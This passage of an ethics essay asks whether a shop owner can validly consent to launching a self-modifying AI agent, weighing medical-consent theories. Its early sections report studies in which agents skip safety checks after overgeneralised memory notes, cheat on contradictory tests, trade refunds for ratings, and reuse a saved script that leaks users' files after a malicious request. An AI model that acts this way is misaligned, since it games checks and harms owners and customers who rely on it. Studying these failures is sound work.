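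*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University and Anthropic, provides the most recent evidence and covers several newer Claude models. Agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking. The agent wrote a note about this and then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of attempts without the note and in 35% to 81% with it, depending on the model and type of task. The notes came only from coding, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks.

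Liang and colleagues also tested whether legitimate repairs could teach agents to cheat. The agents first correctly updated outdated software tests. They then received programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the earlier repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 points, and that of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose from 18% to 19%. Other memories did mislead Fable 5. After users complained that soft feedback had hurt them, its notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

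These scenarios were deliberately difficult, and most of the models came from one company. Even so, an owner could not have predicted the results from the models' general ability. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, stronger models learned to cheat more from the same kind of experience, but Fable 5 did not follow this pattern.

### Small chances over many updates

A small chance of failure at each update can become a large one over time. Suppose that the shop's agent checks every order before paying a refund, and that each update independently has a 0.999 chance of preserving this safeguard. The chance that the safeguard survives 1,000 updates is

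0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. It would still be about 90% after 100 updates, but would fall below half after 693. If the agent updates itself after each of 50 conversations a day, it will reach 1,000 updates in 20 days.

Testing before launch would not reliably reveal the problem. A vendor who tried 300 updates would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. For the safeguard to have a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 updates, the chance of each update destroying it could be no more than about 1 in 19,500. Showing that the rate is this low would take tens of thousands of trial updates under conditions like those in the shop.

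The calculation depends on a strong assumption. In general, the chance that a safeguard survives n updates is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the chance that it survives update i, given that it has survived all the earlier ones. Treating the updates as independent and equally risky sets every pᵢ to 0.999. Real agents may not behave like this, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

An agent's chance of keeping a safeguard through many updates could be higher if failures have a common cause than if they are independent. For example, 90% of agents might have a design that never loses the safeguard, while the other 10% have a weak design with a 1% chance of losing it at each update. If the owner doesn't know which design their agent has, its chance of keeping the safeguard is 99.9% after the first update and about 90% after 1,000, because by then the weak design will almost certainly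 have failed and the other never does. An owner who learned that their agent had the weak design would have good reason not to launch it, so in this case investigating the design could remove much of the owner's ignorance.

The risk can also change from one update to the next. In Shao and colleagues' self-training experiment, safety declined gradually, but their customer-service agent changed suddenly after one rewarded refund. Zhao and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour rose early and then mostly levelled off, but kept rising in some runs of more than 800 steps. Their agents also behaved less safely when they consulted more past experiences at once, even though each was harmless. A launcher who measured the failure rate during the first week could therefore overestimate or underestimate the later risk.

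Finally, the calculation assumes that a lost safeguard never returns. A later update could restore it, or the owner could notice the problem and repair it, but some changes are more likely to last. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the growth of an agent's tool library to a ratchet, because a dangerous tool that proves useful tends to stay through later updates. The owner usually doesn't know the failure rate or whether a lost safeguard will return, so the 37% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

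### Temporary requests and rewritten values

An agent's goals are harder to observe than its payments. The owner knows what instructions they gave, but the agent's goals also depend on its model's training, its memory and the feedback it receives. A change in any of these can change the agent's goals even if the instructions stay the same.

Liang and colleagues found that agents often turned a temporary request into a lasting goal. A user told the agent to "prioritize speed" during one minor task. Depending on the model, between 77% and 99% of the agents' notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes limited it to that task. These notes later led agents to skip safety checks. In the shop, the owner might ask the agent to hurry through a backlog before Christmas. By February the agent could still be putting speed first and skipping address checks.

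Reading the agent's memory would only partly help the owner predict its behaviour. Liang and colleagues compared 599 notes about skipping confirmation with the instructions behind them and judged 93% of the notes broader than the instructions. But the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often the agent would act unsafely. Some agents also overgeneralised when they had the full record of the earlier conversation. An owner could therefore read an accurate memory and still fail to foresee how the agent would apply it.

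Agents can also rewrite their stated values. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 characters in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with personalities ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each character had a fixed profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with an editable copy. When a character had gathered enough important memories, the software showed it both profiles and let it revise the copy.

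Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, were commitments against self-deception, though the instructions for revising the profile did not mention it. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a shorter experiment, ruthless characters also gained a few rules that protected others. Most people would probably welcome these additions, so drift in an agent's stated values is not always for the worse.

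The study does not establish that the agents became better, because Ng and colleagues measured only what the characters wrote about themselves and did not determine whether their conduct changed to match. They tested only one model, with the same 25 characters in every run. They identified the self-deception group after the runs had finished, and no second team has repeated the classification. Many characters died before they could revise anything. Showing a character its old and new profiles side by side may also have encouraged it to tell a story of moral growth, and the model's earlier training may have pulled ruthless characters towards kinder language. The researchers had not yet run a comparison without assigned personalities, which would help to separate these explanations.

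A welcome change can also cause trouble for a launcher who did not expect it. If the shop's agent adopted a strict rule against exaggeration, it might start telling customers that a cheaper kettle elsewhere is just as good. Some owners would be pleased, but others would object because they launched the agent to sell kettles.

### Surroundings that the agent helps to create

Some changes in an agent's surroundings would happen no matter what the owner launched. The Christmas rush comes every year, so the owner can treat it as a known risk. The owner can easily imagine a new law on refunds or a rival's bankruptcy, but would find it hard to estimate the probability of either. A new kind of online fraud may be a complete surprise.

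The agent causes other changes itself and then learns from them. Suppose that one customer in fifty asks for a refund they are not owed. The agent pays some of them, and they mention it online. Six months later, one customer in ten is asking for one. Those who get the money give five stars, so the agent's memory fills with apparent evidence that refunds please customers, and it pays more of them. Running the agent on last year's messages would not reveal this loop, because last year's customers had never dealt with the agent. A trial with real customers would be a better test, but a short one might end before word had spread.

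A malicious user can also change an agent in ways that later harm other people. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard set-up. Much later, someone else asks for the standard set-up, and the agent leaks their files too. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, alternating malicious and harmless tasks. They then erased everything except the agents' saved skills and gave the agents new harmless tasks. The earlier harm carried over in 15 of the 21 combinations. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the harm began with malicious requests rather than spontaneous drift. But the launcher cannot know in advance who will use the agent, and an affected party may suffer because of a stranger's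 earlier request.

Surroundings can make an agent more cautious as well. In an experiment from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could edit the file that sets their core behaviour. The researchers gave one of the edited files to four models and tried 30 attacks that used hidden or deceptive instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% on Qwen3-32B, but on two of the others only one fewer attack succeeded.

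The researchers attributed the result to the large amount of security discussion on Moltbook. They tested only one edited file, and a forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect. Before the experiment, nobody could have read the posts the agents would learn from, because people and other agents had not written them yet.

### Foreseeing kinds of failure

A sceptic could reply that people can foresee the kinds of failure, if not each instance. Das and colleagues built their tests around four kinds of harm: breaching privacy, carrying information or permissions into the wrong setting, stating unsupported things as facts, and weakening safeguards. They then found many examples of each. Chen and colleagues sort failures by the part of the agent where they begin, such as its memory or tools. Similarly, an employer cannot predict every mistake a new employee will make, but knows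 that employees can be careless or dishonest and prepares for both.

Even if this objection is right, someone launching an agent can know what kinds of failure to expect, which is enough to write general limits, like the owner's rule on damaged or missing goods. A list of known failures also turns many surprises into known risks of unknown probability, and it shows the owner which parts of the agent to inspect. Once researchers have published such a list, a vendor who ignores it cannot plausibly claim that nobody could have known about those failures.

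But an owner who has a list of the kinds of failure still doesn't know how likely each one is. Given the same sort of customer-service history, GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in every case and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. The list also doesn't show where a failure will appear. Chen and colleagues note that something in an agent's memory can later become part of a plan, an input to a tool or a rule in a workflow. The more general a category is, the less it helps with a decision. "Weakening safeguards" could mean one unchecked address or a large payment to the wrong account, and an owner might accept the first risk but not the second.

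Lists also reflect the failures that people have already noticed or thought to test for. Ng and colleagues recognised the commitments against self-deception as a group only when they reviewed what the characters had written. A careful launcher can learn beforehand what kinds of failure tend to occur and guard against many of them, but cannot learn which ones their own agent will develop, which conversations will cause them or how much harm will result. Whether consent can be valid without those facts is a separate question.

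## Whether unavoidable ignorance makes the consent invalid

A critic could argue that the shop owner's remaining ignorance makes their consent to the agent invalid:

1. Consent is valid only if the person giving it knows the facts that are material to the decision.
2. For an adaptive agent, the material facts include its later behaviour, goals and surroundings.
3. Nobody can know these facts at launch.
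4. Therefore, nobody can give valid consent to an adaptive agent at launch.

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this problem "radical ignorance". A fact is material if it bears on what the person values or wants to achieve. According to *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023), whether a needle is 16-gauge or 18-gauge is not material to a patient's decision about a blood test, but a risk of infertility is clearly material to a decision about treatment.

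### Full and adequate information

The first premise is ambiguous, because "the facts" could mean all the material facts or enough of them. If it means all of them, the conclusion follows, but the premise would also rule out consent to most medical research. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, describe a trial of a drug with four risks, two known to the researcher and two that nobody has discovered. She tells a volunteer about the two she knows and adds that there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer agrees to take the drug. Millum and Bromwich think this consent is clearly valid. If it weren't, researchers could hardly ever test a new drug on people, since they run trials partly to discover its risks.

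No consent is fully informed in this sense, so the owner's incomplete knowledge is not a special objection to adaptive agents. The phrase "fully informed" has also caused some confusion. In 2012, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called consent "fully informed" when a competent patient had received full disclosure, understood it and agreed voluntarily. A later version of the entry lists the same conditions but calls the consent "sufficiently informed". Both versions require the patient to understand everything the doctor has disclosed, which is much less than everything that bears on the decision.

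If the first premise requires knowing only enough of the material facts, it is far more plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows. The critic must also show that an owner cannot learn enough of those facts before launch.

The other two premises need narrowing as well. Some of the agent's later behaviour is material, such as whether it will leak customers' addresses, but the exact wording of a reply it will send in March matters about as much as the gauge of a needle. The owner can also know some of the material facts. If the agent has a fixed limit on payments, for example, the owner knows something important about all its later versions. The critic can still make the more modest argument that the owner doesn't know enough, because they can't tell how likely the serious failures are in their own shop and because there may be others that nobody has imagined.

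### Surrogacy, parenthood and psychedelic therapy

Medical ethicists have debated arguments of this kind since at least 1989, when the philosophers Susan Dodds and Karen Jones wrote about surrogacy contracts, in which a woman agrees to carry a child and hand it over after the birth. Dodds and Jones assumed for the sake of argument that she signs voluntarily. She may expect to feel no attachment to the child, and may try to avoid it, but she can't be sure she will succeed. If she becomes attached, her feelings matter to the decision, but she can consider them only after she has signed. Dodds and Jones concluded that these contracts are morally impermissible because they risk violating the surrogate's autonomy. Terese McFadden, a former surrogate, wrote in 1988 that near the end of her pregnancy she realised she wanted to keep the baby.

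The doctor in such a case can tell the woman everything that is known about surrogacy, including that nobody can predict how she will feel. If her consent still falls short, it is because she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to, and no further explanation could give her that understanding.

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes the difficulty more generally. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core values or preferences. One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire. Someone who loves sunbathing can't imagine what being a vampire is like, and would hate sunlight after becoming one. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. New parents learn something that looking after other people's children couldn't teach them, and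 they often come to care about different things.

This causes trouble for a standard method of making decisions. To compare options, a person multiplies the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose the shop's agent has a 90% chance of earning the owner an extra 1,000 dollars a month and a 10% chance of losing them 2,000. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000, or 700 dollars a month. According to Paul, someone deciding whether to have a child can't do this calculation. They can't assign a value to parenthood because they don't know what it would be like for them. They also don't know whether to use their present preferences or the ones they would have as a parent.

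Asking other parents would not solve the problem. Paul thinks that if someone who doesn't want a child has one because surveys show that parents are more satisfied, they give up their autonomy. Jacobs adds that even if no vampire regretted becoming one, this would not be very reassuring, because vampires judge their lives by vampire values.

Jacobs applies Paul's account to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin with a therapist's support. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants said that their values had changed for the better and 5% for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25% and 7%. In another study, the participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had repeatedly failed to quit. Those who succeeded after taking psilocybin often said later that quitting, their reason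 for joining the study, was one of the least important effects.

In Jacobs's account, informed consent has two functions. It authorises the treatment, so that the doctor doesn't violate the patient's rights, and it helps the patient choose a treatment that fits their values. Jacobs thinks patients can authorise psychedelic therapy if therapists prepare them thoroughly, for instance by describing the possible changes in outlook and introducing them to former patients. But this preparation can't show patients what the experience will be like or which values they will have afterwards, so they can't judge whether the therapy suits them and have to make a "leap of faith".

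Jacobs compares consenting under unavoidable ignorance to paying 20 dollars to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, where a 1 wins a surprise. The gamble may be foolish, but the gambler still chooses autonomously. Jacobs expects more of consent in medicine because doctors know more than their patients and have a duty to look after them.

Jacobs argues that if medical consent requires patients to understand the material facts, doctors shouldn't make an exception when those facts can't be known in advance. They wouldn't accept a patient's failure to understand the material facts for any other treatment. On this view, knowing that some of the therapy's effects are unknowable in advance does not make patients sufficiently informed.

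Even so, Jacobs doesn't conclude that the therapy is wrong. If informed consent is impossible, nobody can require it, and medicine has other ways to make treatment legitimate. For example, doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies, and relatives make decisions for patients who can't decide for themselves. Jacobs would still require patients to authorise the therapy. Therapists should also warn them that it may be one of the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that some people find the changes unwelcome, and that the illness they came with may later seem unimportant.

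### Villiger's defence of consent under ignorance

In a detailed 2024 reply to these arguments, Daniel Villiger argues that irreducible ignorance does not prevent informed consent if doctors discuss that ignorance openly. Fyfe and Lanphier discuss his reply in *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025).

Part of the case is evidence that people can partly imagine even a transformative outcome. Some people with body integrity identity disorder want a surgeon to remove a healthy limb because their body doesn't match their sense of who they are. Many rehearse by tying up a leg and using crutches, which teaches them how they will get about and how strangers will react. In a study of 21 people who had the amputation, the participants were very happy with their bodies and none regretted the surgery. Most surrogate mothers in follow-up studies don't regret their decision either.

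Villiger admits that low regret is weak evidence of understanding. A treatment can change people so that they value a result they would have refused if they had foreseen it, and someone who fully understood a risk may still regret taking it if it turns out badly. In one study, people were about equally bad at predicting how they would feel about transformative and ordinary experiences. This suggests that transformative experiences are not unusually hard to foresee, but it could also mean that patients understand many ordinary treatments less well than doctors assume.

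Informed consent gradually replaced a system in which doctors decided what was best, and patients needed enough information to assess the doctor's advice and choose for themselves. Villiger's main argument is that patients can do this without knowing what every outcome would feel like, and that they can understand that a treatment might change their values in unpredictable ways much as they understand any other risk. Villiger notes that even Julian Savulescu, whose account of autonomous choice is one of the most demanding, lets patients choose the unknown after they have gathered as many facts about it as they can.

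Villiger adds that a duty to inform can't extend to facts that nobody can know. For example, a doctor does nothing wrong by not telling a patient how a new ability to hear will feel. This is true, but it shows only that the doctor is blameless. A doctor who operates on an unconscious patient breaches no duty by failing to obtain consent, yet the patient still hasn't consented. The argument for valid consent has to rest on what the patient understands, including the limits of everyone's knowledge.

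Finally, Villiger warns that denying the validity of such consent would be paternalistic. If nobody could consent to a transformative treatment, doctors would presumably have to refuse it, so a rule meant to protect patients' choices would remove one of those choices. This objection is serious for Dodds and Jones, who wanted to rule out surrogacy contracts, but weaker against Jacobs, who would allow the therapy on a different basis. In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger instead leaves open whether Jacobs is right about what consent requires and argues that patients could meet the requirement anyway.

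The law seems closer to Villiger's position. Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, replies to an argument that abortion is transformative and that consent to it may therefore be less stable than people assume. Sakr points out that the law requires patients to be told the material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives and to choose voluntarily, but doesn't require them to predict how a decision will change their values. If it did, almost nobody could consent to major surgery, and consent to continuing a pregnancy would be as doubtful as consent to ending one.

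### How much a person must understand

Whether ignorance invalidates consent depends largely on how much understanding valid consent requires. Millum and Bromwich set the lowest requirement. In their view, a person must understand that they are being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting. Someone can lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it, and a volunteer can agree to an injection without understanding its risks.

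Millum and Bromwich's view sounds lax, but they were trying to make sense of common practice. In a survey of American patients in cancer trials, 29% wrongly believed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment was the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% weren't sure. If valid consent required patients to understand such facts, many trials would be proceeding without it. Yet there has been no outcry, and researchers have carried on much as before.

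Millum and Bromwich are stricter about disclosure. A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear it. In a variant of their drug trial example, the researcher also knows about risk C but still mentions only A, B and the possibility of unknown risks. The volunteer understands the same things as before, but Millum and Bromwich judge the consent invalid because the researcher has controlled the volunteer's decision by withholding C. This applies even if she only wanted to spare the volunteer worry.

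They also recognise duties beyond obtaining valid consent. In one example, a man called Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of an experimental brain implant. He understands that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may be valid, but the doctor should still hesitate to enrol him. The more a person stands to lose, the more effort researchers should make to help them decide well.

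Tom Beauchamp, who wrote about autonomous authorisation with Ruth Faden, takes a middle position. He holds that a patient doesn't need complete understanding and that grasping the material facts is usually enough, but that missing a single fact can sometimes make their understanding inadequate. His wording doesn't settle whether a fact that nobody can know counts as missing in this sense. Villiger thinks it doesn't, provided the patient knows the gap exists. Jacobs demands the most, requiring the patient to understand enough to judge which option fits their values.

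Some philosophers think the difference between ignorance and false belief also matters. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither reduces a person's autonomy, although either can undermine their consent. Taylor contrasts this with Arnon Keren and Ori Lev's view that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. The distinction is useful in the shop because an owner who knows that the agent will change, but not how, can set a spending limit and check its notes, while one who wrongly believes that it will stay as it was in the demonstration has no reason to do either.

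### From patients to launchers

Villiger's reply concerns patients. Someone launching an agent is in a different position in several ways, some of which make consent easier. Launching an agent doesn't usually transform the person who launches it. The agent's notes and habits change, but the owner still cares about money, customers and the shop's reputation much as before, and knows what losing 2,000 dollars would mean to them. The owner can therefore fill in many of the values in the expected-value calculation, but few of the probabilities.

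Paul's argument about parenthood therefore doesn't apply directly to the owner. Jacobs's argument doesn't either, because it depends mainly on patients' values changing. Paul would not let a prospective parent defer to survey results, but a shop owner can sensibly rely on reports from other shops, since the choice is about money and service rather than who the owner will become. These reports are of limited use only because agents that start out identical soon behave differently.

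The relationship between the parties is different too. Jacobs accepts a lower standard of understanding outside medicine. For example, someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has still agreed to pay for it. A vendor selling software to a shop does not owe the owner a doctor's duty of care, so even Jacobs might accept the owner's consent on less information than a patient would need. A clinic that launches an agent to advise its patients could not rely on this lower standard, because it does owe them that duty.

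In other respects the owner is worse off than an ordinary patient. Jacobs notes that patients choosing between standard treatments usually hear how likely each one is to work and to cause side effects. The owner often has no such figures, and may be unable to imagine some of the failures. Taylor mentions an eighteenth-century surgeon who didn't know how to sterilise an operating theatre because he had no concept of sterilisation.

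#### Other people bear some of the risk

A patient mostly risks their own body, but the owner also puts customers at risk. This weakens Villiger's warning about paternalism, because stopping someone from taking a risk is paternalistic when it is done for their own good, but not when it is done to protect others. Green (2023) similarly points out in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms, but the bystanders it might hit never do.

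Medical decisions can also affect others. A surrogate who changes her mind, for instance, affects the child and the couple who hoped to raise it. But an agent may deal with thousands of people who had no part in the decision to launch it.

The risk to customers doesn't invalidate the owner's consent to risking their own money, but it means that this consent justifies less than it would in medicine. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025) describes consent as "not a panacea to absolve all risks and burdens". An owner could understand the agent as well as anyone can and still wrong customers by launching it without protecting their data.

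#### A warning can be too vague to help

Villiger's position requires open discussion of what nobody knows. But an owner who is told only that "the agent may do anything" can't compare it with a rival agent that carries the same warning, or decide how much to spend on precautions. Volunteers in drug trials also face unknown risks, but they usually know the dose and how researchers will monitor them. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, a paper on monitoring drug safety, researchers seeking consent must explain both the uncertainties and the measures to prevent and limit harm.

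A vendor can do something similar by stating what the agent can't do. Suppose the agent saves the owner 3,000 dollars a month in wages, and a reliable limit keeps total refunds to 2,000 dollars a month. Even if every refund were a mistake, the owner would still be 1,000 dollars ahead, counting only wages and refunds. They can reasonably accept that risk without knowing its probability, because they can afford the worst case. The harm from a leaked address has no such limit, and the owner may not be able to put a price on it. The vendor could make that risk easier to judge by keeping addresses in a separate system that the agent can't read.

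A vague warning is also a problem on Millum and Bromwich's minimal view, because the owner must understand what they are permitting. Millum and Bromwich mention "I would like to do something to your body" as a very general way to describe a medical procedure. A patient who heard only this wouldn't know which rights they were giving up. An owner who permits "whatever the agent becomes" is in much the same position, which is another reason to prefer the bounded reading of consent to the blanket one.

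The owner and the vendor may also understand the same permission differently. In their earlier paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich analyse shared understanding as the overlap between what one person conveys and what the other takes them to mean. If the vendor means an agent that rewrites its own memory, and the owner thinks of the agent in the demonstration, they do not share an understanding of self-modification, and the owner can fairly claim never to have agreed to it.

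#### The vendor may know more than it discloses

A vendor can also use unavoidable ignorance as an excuse. Suppose its agent started paying for good ratings in four of the first ten shops that tried it. The vendor tells the next owner only that the agent "may change in unexpected ways". The warning is true and the owner understands it, but the vendor knew about the payments, had reason to think them relevant, and could expect an owner to want to know. This case matches Millum and Bromwich's second drug trial, and the owner's consent is invalid for the same reason.

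The owner usually can't tell this vendor from an honest one that has seen no failures, because both give the same warning. But the owner could ask what the vendor has tested, what went wrong and what it has chosen not to measure. An evasive answer would be a reason not to launch, and a false one would clearly invalidate the consent.

Other vendors may be ignorant because they haven't tested their agent or read published research, such as Shao and colleagues' work on refunds and ratings. Millum and Bromwich discuss a researcher who has missed a risk reported in prominent journals. They think she has failed in her duty to keep up with her field. But they think the volunteer's consent is still valid, because she can't control the volunteer's decision by withholding something she doesn't know. Villiger allows that negligent ignorance might invalidate consent. His suggestion seems better suited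 to software, because otherwise a vendor could protect its sales by never testing what the agent learns.

### What the shop owner would need to know

The table applies these positions to the shop. Their authors wrote about medicine, so the entries extend their reasoning to a new case.

| Position | What the owner would need | Could the consent be valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Millum and Bromwich | To understand that "launch" gives permission, how to refuse, and that the agent will keep changing; to hear the relevant risks the vendor knows about | Yes, if the vendor withholds nothing relevant |
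| Beauchamp, as Villiger reads him | To grasp the main risks and benefits, and which important facts nobody knows | Yes |
| Keren and Lev | To have no important false beliefs about the agent | Yes, if the owner treats open questions as open |
| Jacobs | To know enough to judge whether the agent fits their values | As authorisation, yes; as an informed choice, only if limits make the unknown risks acceptable |
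| Dodds and Jones | To know in advance how the material facts will turn out | No |

Under Millum and Bromwich's view, the vendor could meet the requirement for understanding with a few plain sentences on the launch screen. The vendor would tell the owner that the agent rewrites its own notes and tools and will keep acting afterward, and that the owner can decline or choose a version that doesn't learn. A link to forty pages of terms would not be enough if the vendor knew that owners never read them.

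Villiger's reading of Beauchamp calls for a longer conversation. The vendor might explain that service agents have learned to trade refunds for good ratings, and that this agent showed no such habit in 300 trial updates. The vendor should add that 300 updates could easily miss a rare failure, and that it can't estimate the risk in this shop. It would then describe the limits on payments and access to customers' data, and check that the owner understood both the limits and the uncertainty. An owner who then went ahead would know about as much as anyone could.

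To satisfy Keren and Lev, the vendor would have to look for mistakes in the owner's understanding. It could ask how the owner expects the agent to behave after six months. If the owner replied "the same as today, but faster", the vendor should correct that false belief before accepting their consent. An owner who said "I don't know, so I'll check the refunds every week" would understand the situation well enough.

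Jacobs would want the vendor to find out what the owner cares about. An owner who mainly wants to save money may be satisfied with a cap on refunds. Another may have built the shop's reputation on treating every customer alike, and nobody can tell them whether the agent will learn to favour customers who leave good ratings. The second owner can authorise the launch but can't judge whether it fits their values. They may do better with an agent that doesn't learn. Under Sakr's account of the law, the vendor would also have to mention this alternative. Patients facing a difficult pregnancy may find every option unpredictable, but a shop owner can usually choose something familiar, such as hiring another employee.

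Only the standard implied by Dodds and Jones makes the owner's consent invalid no matter how careful the vendor is. That standard would also invalidate the volunteer's consent to a drug with undiscovered risks, so someone who accepts that volunteers can give valid consent should reject the critic's general argument. Consent to a particular launch can still be invalid if the vendor hides a known risk, the owner misunderstands what they are permitting, or the possible losses aren't limited enough for a reasonable choice.

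The customers' position is weaker. Suppose the agent keeps notes on their complaints and needs their permission to do so. Even on Millum and Bromwich's minimal view, a customer must realise that someone is asking for their consent and know how to refuse. A person who types a question about a late parcel may not know that the agent will remember it or use it to decide how to treat them next year. The owner could tell them and offer a way to reach the shop without the agent. Until the owner does both, these customers haven't given valid consent, even if the agent never changes in a surprising way.

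## Why a power to revoke might make up for missing knowledge

An owner who can cancel the agent at any time takes a smaller risk than one who can't, even if both have read the same warnings. If nobody can tell the owner what the agent will become, the owner can at least keep the power to withdraw permission after finding out. Angela Sun's *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (2025) sets out an argument connecting this power to how much a person must know before consenting.

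### Sun's argument from informed consent

Sun begins with a viral video from 2013. A woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, about to drop a hundred metres on a rope swing. She repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, that she doesn't want him to push her, and he assures her that he won't. Then he pushes her. Jessica later explained that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he did. Like Odysseus, who had his crew keep him tied to the mast, she wanted her earlier decision to outweigh her later one. Sun argues that Clayton still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent by the time he pushed her.

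One of Sun's two arguments for this concerns information:

1. Consent to something serious is valid only if the person knows enough about it, and they need to know more when more is at stake.
2. Making the consent irrevocable raises the stakes.
3. Irrevocable consent therefore requires more information than revocable consent to the same act.
4. Some of that information is about the person's later self, and they can't have it yet.
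5. Therefore, irrevocable consent is not sufficiently informed.

The first step explains why a patient needs to know more about an operation than about a haircut. To explain the second, Sun compares two clothes shops. In a shop with a generous return policy, a customer may buy a sweater without much thought. If all sales are final, the same customer might check the fit and read the care instructions first, because a mistake with the same sweater would cost more.

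Sun illustrates the fourth step with an example in which a designer offers a woman a dress for a gala in a year's time. She can try it on, see how it photographs and learn everything there is to know about it. She is then in an excellent position to agree to wear it tonight, but in a worse position to agree to wear it unaltered in a year, no matter what, because by then she may have gained weight, become pregnant or stopped liking the style. Similarly, Sun accepts that Jessica might learn enough about canyon swinging by watching dozens of videos and talking to friends who were glad of a push, but Jessica still wouldn't know how she would feel at the edge.

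On Sun's view, someone who knows enough to agree to an act, but not enough to agree to it irrevocably, gives consent that is valid until they revoke it. Jessica's original consent was of this kind, so if she had never changed her mind, Clayton would have had her permission to push her. A patient who knows too little about an operation, by contrast, hasn't validly consented to it at all.

This result also suggests an answer to Dodds and Jones, who objected that a surrogate mother can't take her later feelings into account when she signs. Those feelings matter so much because the contract obliges her to hand over the child whatever they turn out to be. If she could change her mind after the birth, she could act on them, though the couple hoping to raise the child would then be left uncertain whether they could.

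The argument has a gap between its last two steps. Everyone lacks some information about their later self, but whether they lack too much depends on the stakes and on how far ahead they are deciding. Sun leaves it to other writers to say exactly how much information consent requires, and limits the discussion to cases where acting without consent would be seriously wrong. Sun also points out that the argument does not show that irrevocability is wrong in itself. If people could know enough about their future selves, the argument would give no reason to let them change their minds.

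### The same disclosure for two launches

Suppose a vendor gives two shop owners the same honest explanation of how the agent may change and what its trials could have missed. The first can cancel on any day, while the second signs a three-year contract with no right to withdraw.

If the agent picks up bad habits, it will drive away 4,000 dollars of trade a month. The first owner, who checks the accounts monthly, would lose about 4,000 dollars before stopping it. The second could lose 144,000. On Sun's account, the first owner may know enough to give valid consent, while the second doesn't know enough to give up the right to withdraw. The vendor can't supply the missing knowledge with a longer explanation, because some of the facts don't exist yet, but it can change the contract's terms.

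The owner's missing information differs from Jessica's. Launching an agent is unlikely to change what the owner values, so Sun's point about the later self has less force. The owner's circumstances may still change, for example if they fall ill or start selling medicines. But an adaptive agent also changes, unlike the dress in Sun's example, which stays the same for a year. The owner therefore lacks information about the thing they are agreeing to, whereas Sun was willing to assume Jessica could learn what she needed to know about the dress. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software permissions, which can stop being appropriate during a task, especially if the agent learns or modifies itself.

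Sun's solution also assumes that somebody can act on the revocation. Until Clayton pushes, he can respect Jessica's "no" by doing nothing. Similarly, a vendor can honour a cancellation even if the owner once promised never to cancel. But after an irrevocable launch, nobody can reliably stop the agent, so it will carry on even if the owner withdraws permission.

A defender of irrevocable launches could reply that a launch is like the push, which Jessica could validly have agreed to a moment beforehand even though nobody can undo it. But she knows roughly how the short fall will end, whereas a launch begins a long series of actions, including some of kinds that nobody has thought of. If the launch counts as a single act, all of those actions are at stake in it, so the owner needs to know a great deal before agreeing.

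### From bodies to property

Sun defends the conclusion only for consent to what others do to a person's body and accepts that consent about property can be irrevocable. For instance, someone who gives a present can't demand it back. Sun expects the rules for bodies and property to differ, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to a shop owner's refund budget.

Sun's second argument is that a person's body is where their experience meets the rest of the world, and that nobody has the authority to stop their later self from protecting it. This is why Sun thinks Jessica's refusal counts even if fear has clouded her judgement. The argument doesn't apply to the owner of an agent that pays refunds, because the agent doesn't touch the owner's body. It could apply to some other people affected by agents, such as a patient whom a care robot lifts out of bed. The patient could then withdraw consent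 to being lifted, whatever they had signed.

None of the premises in the argument from informed consent are about bodies, but gifts are a problem for it. A woman who gives her nephew a car can't be sure she won't need it next year. If ignorance of her later self were enough to make her consent revocable, she could take the car back, but few people think she can.

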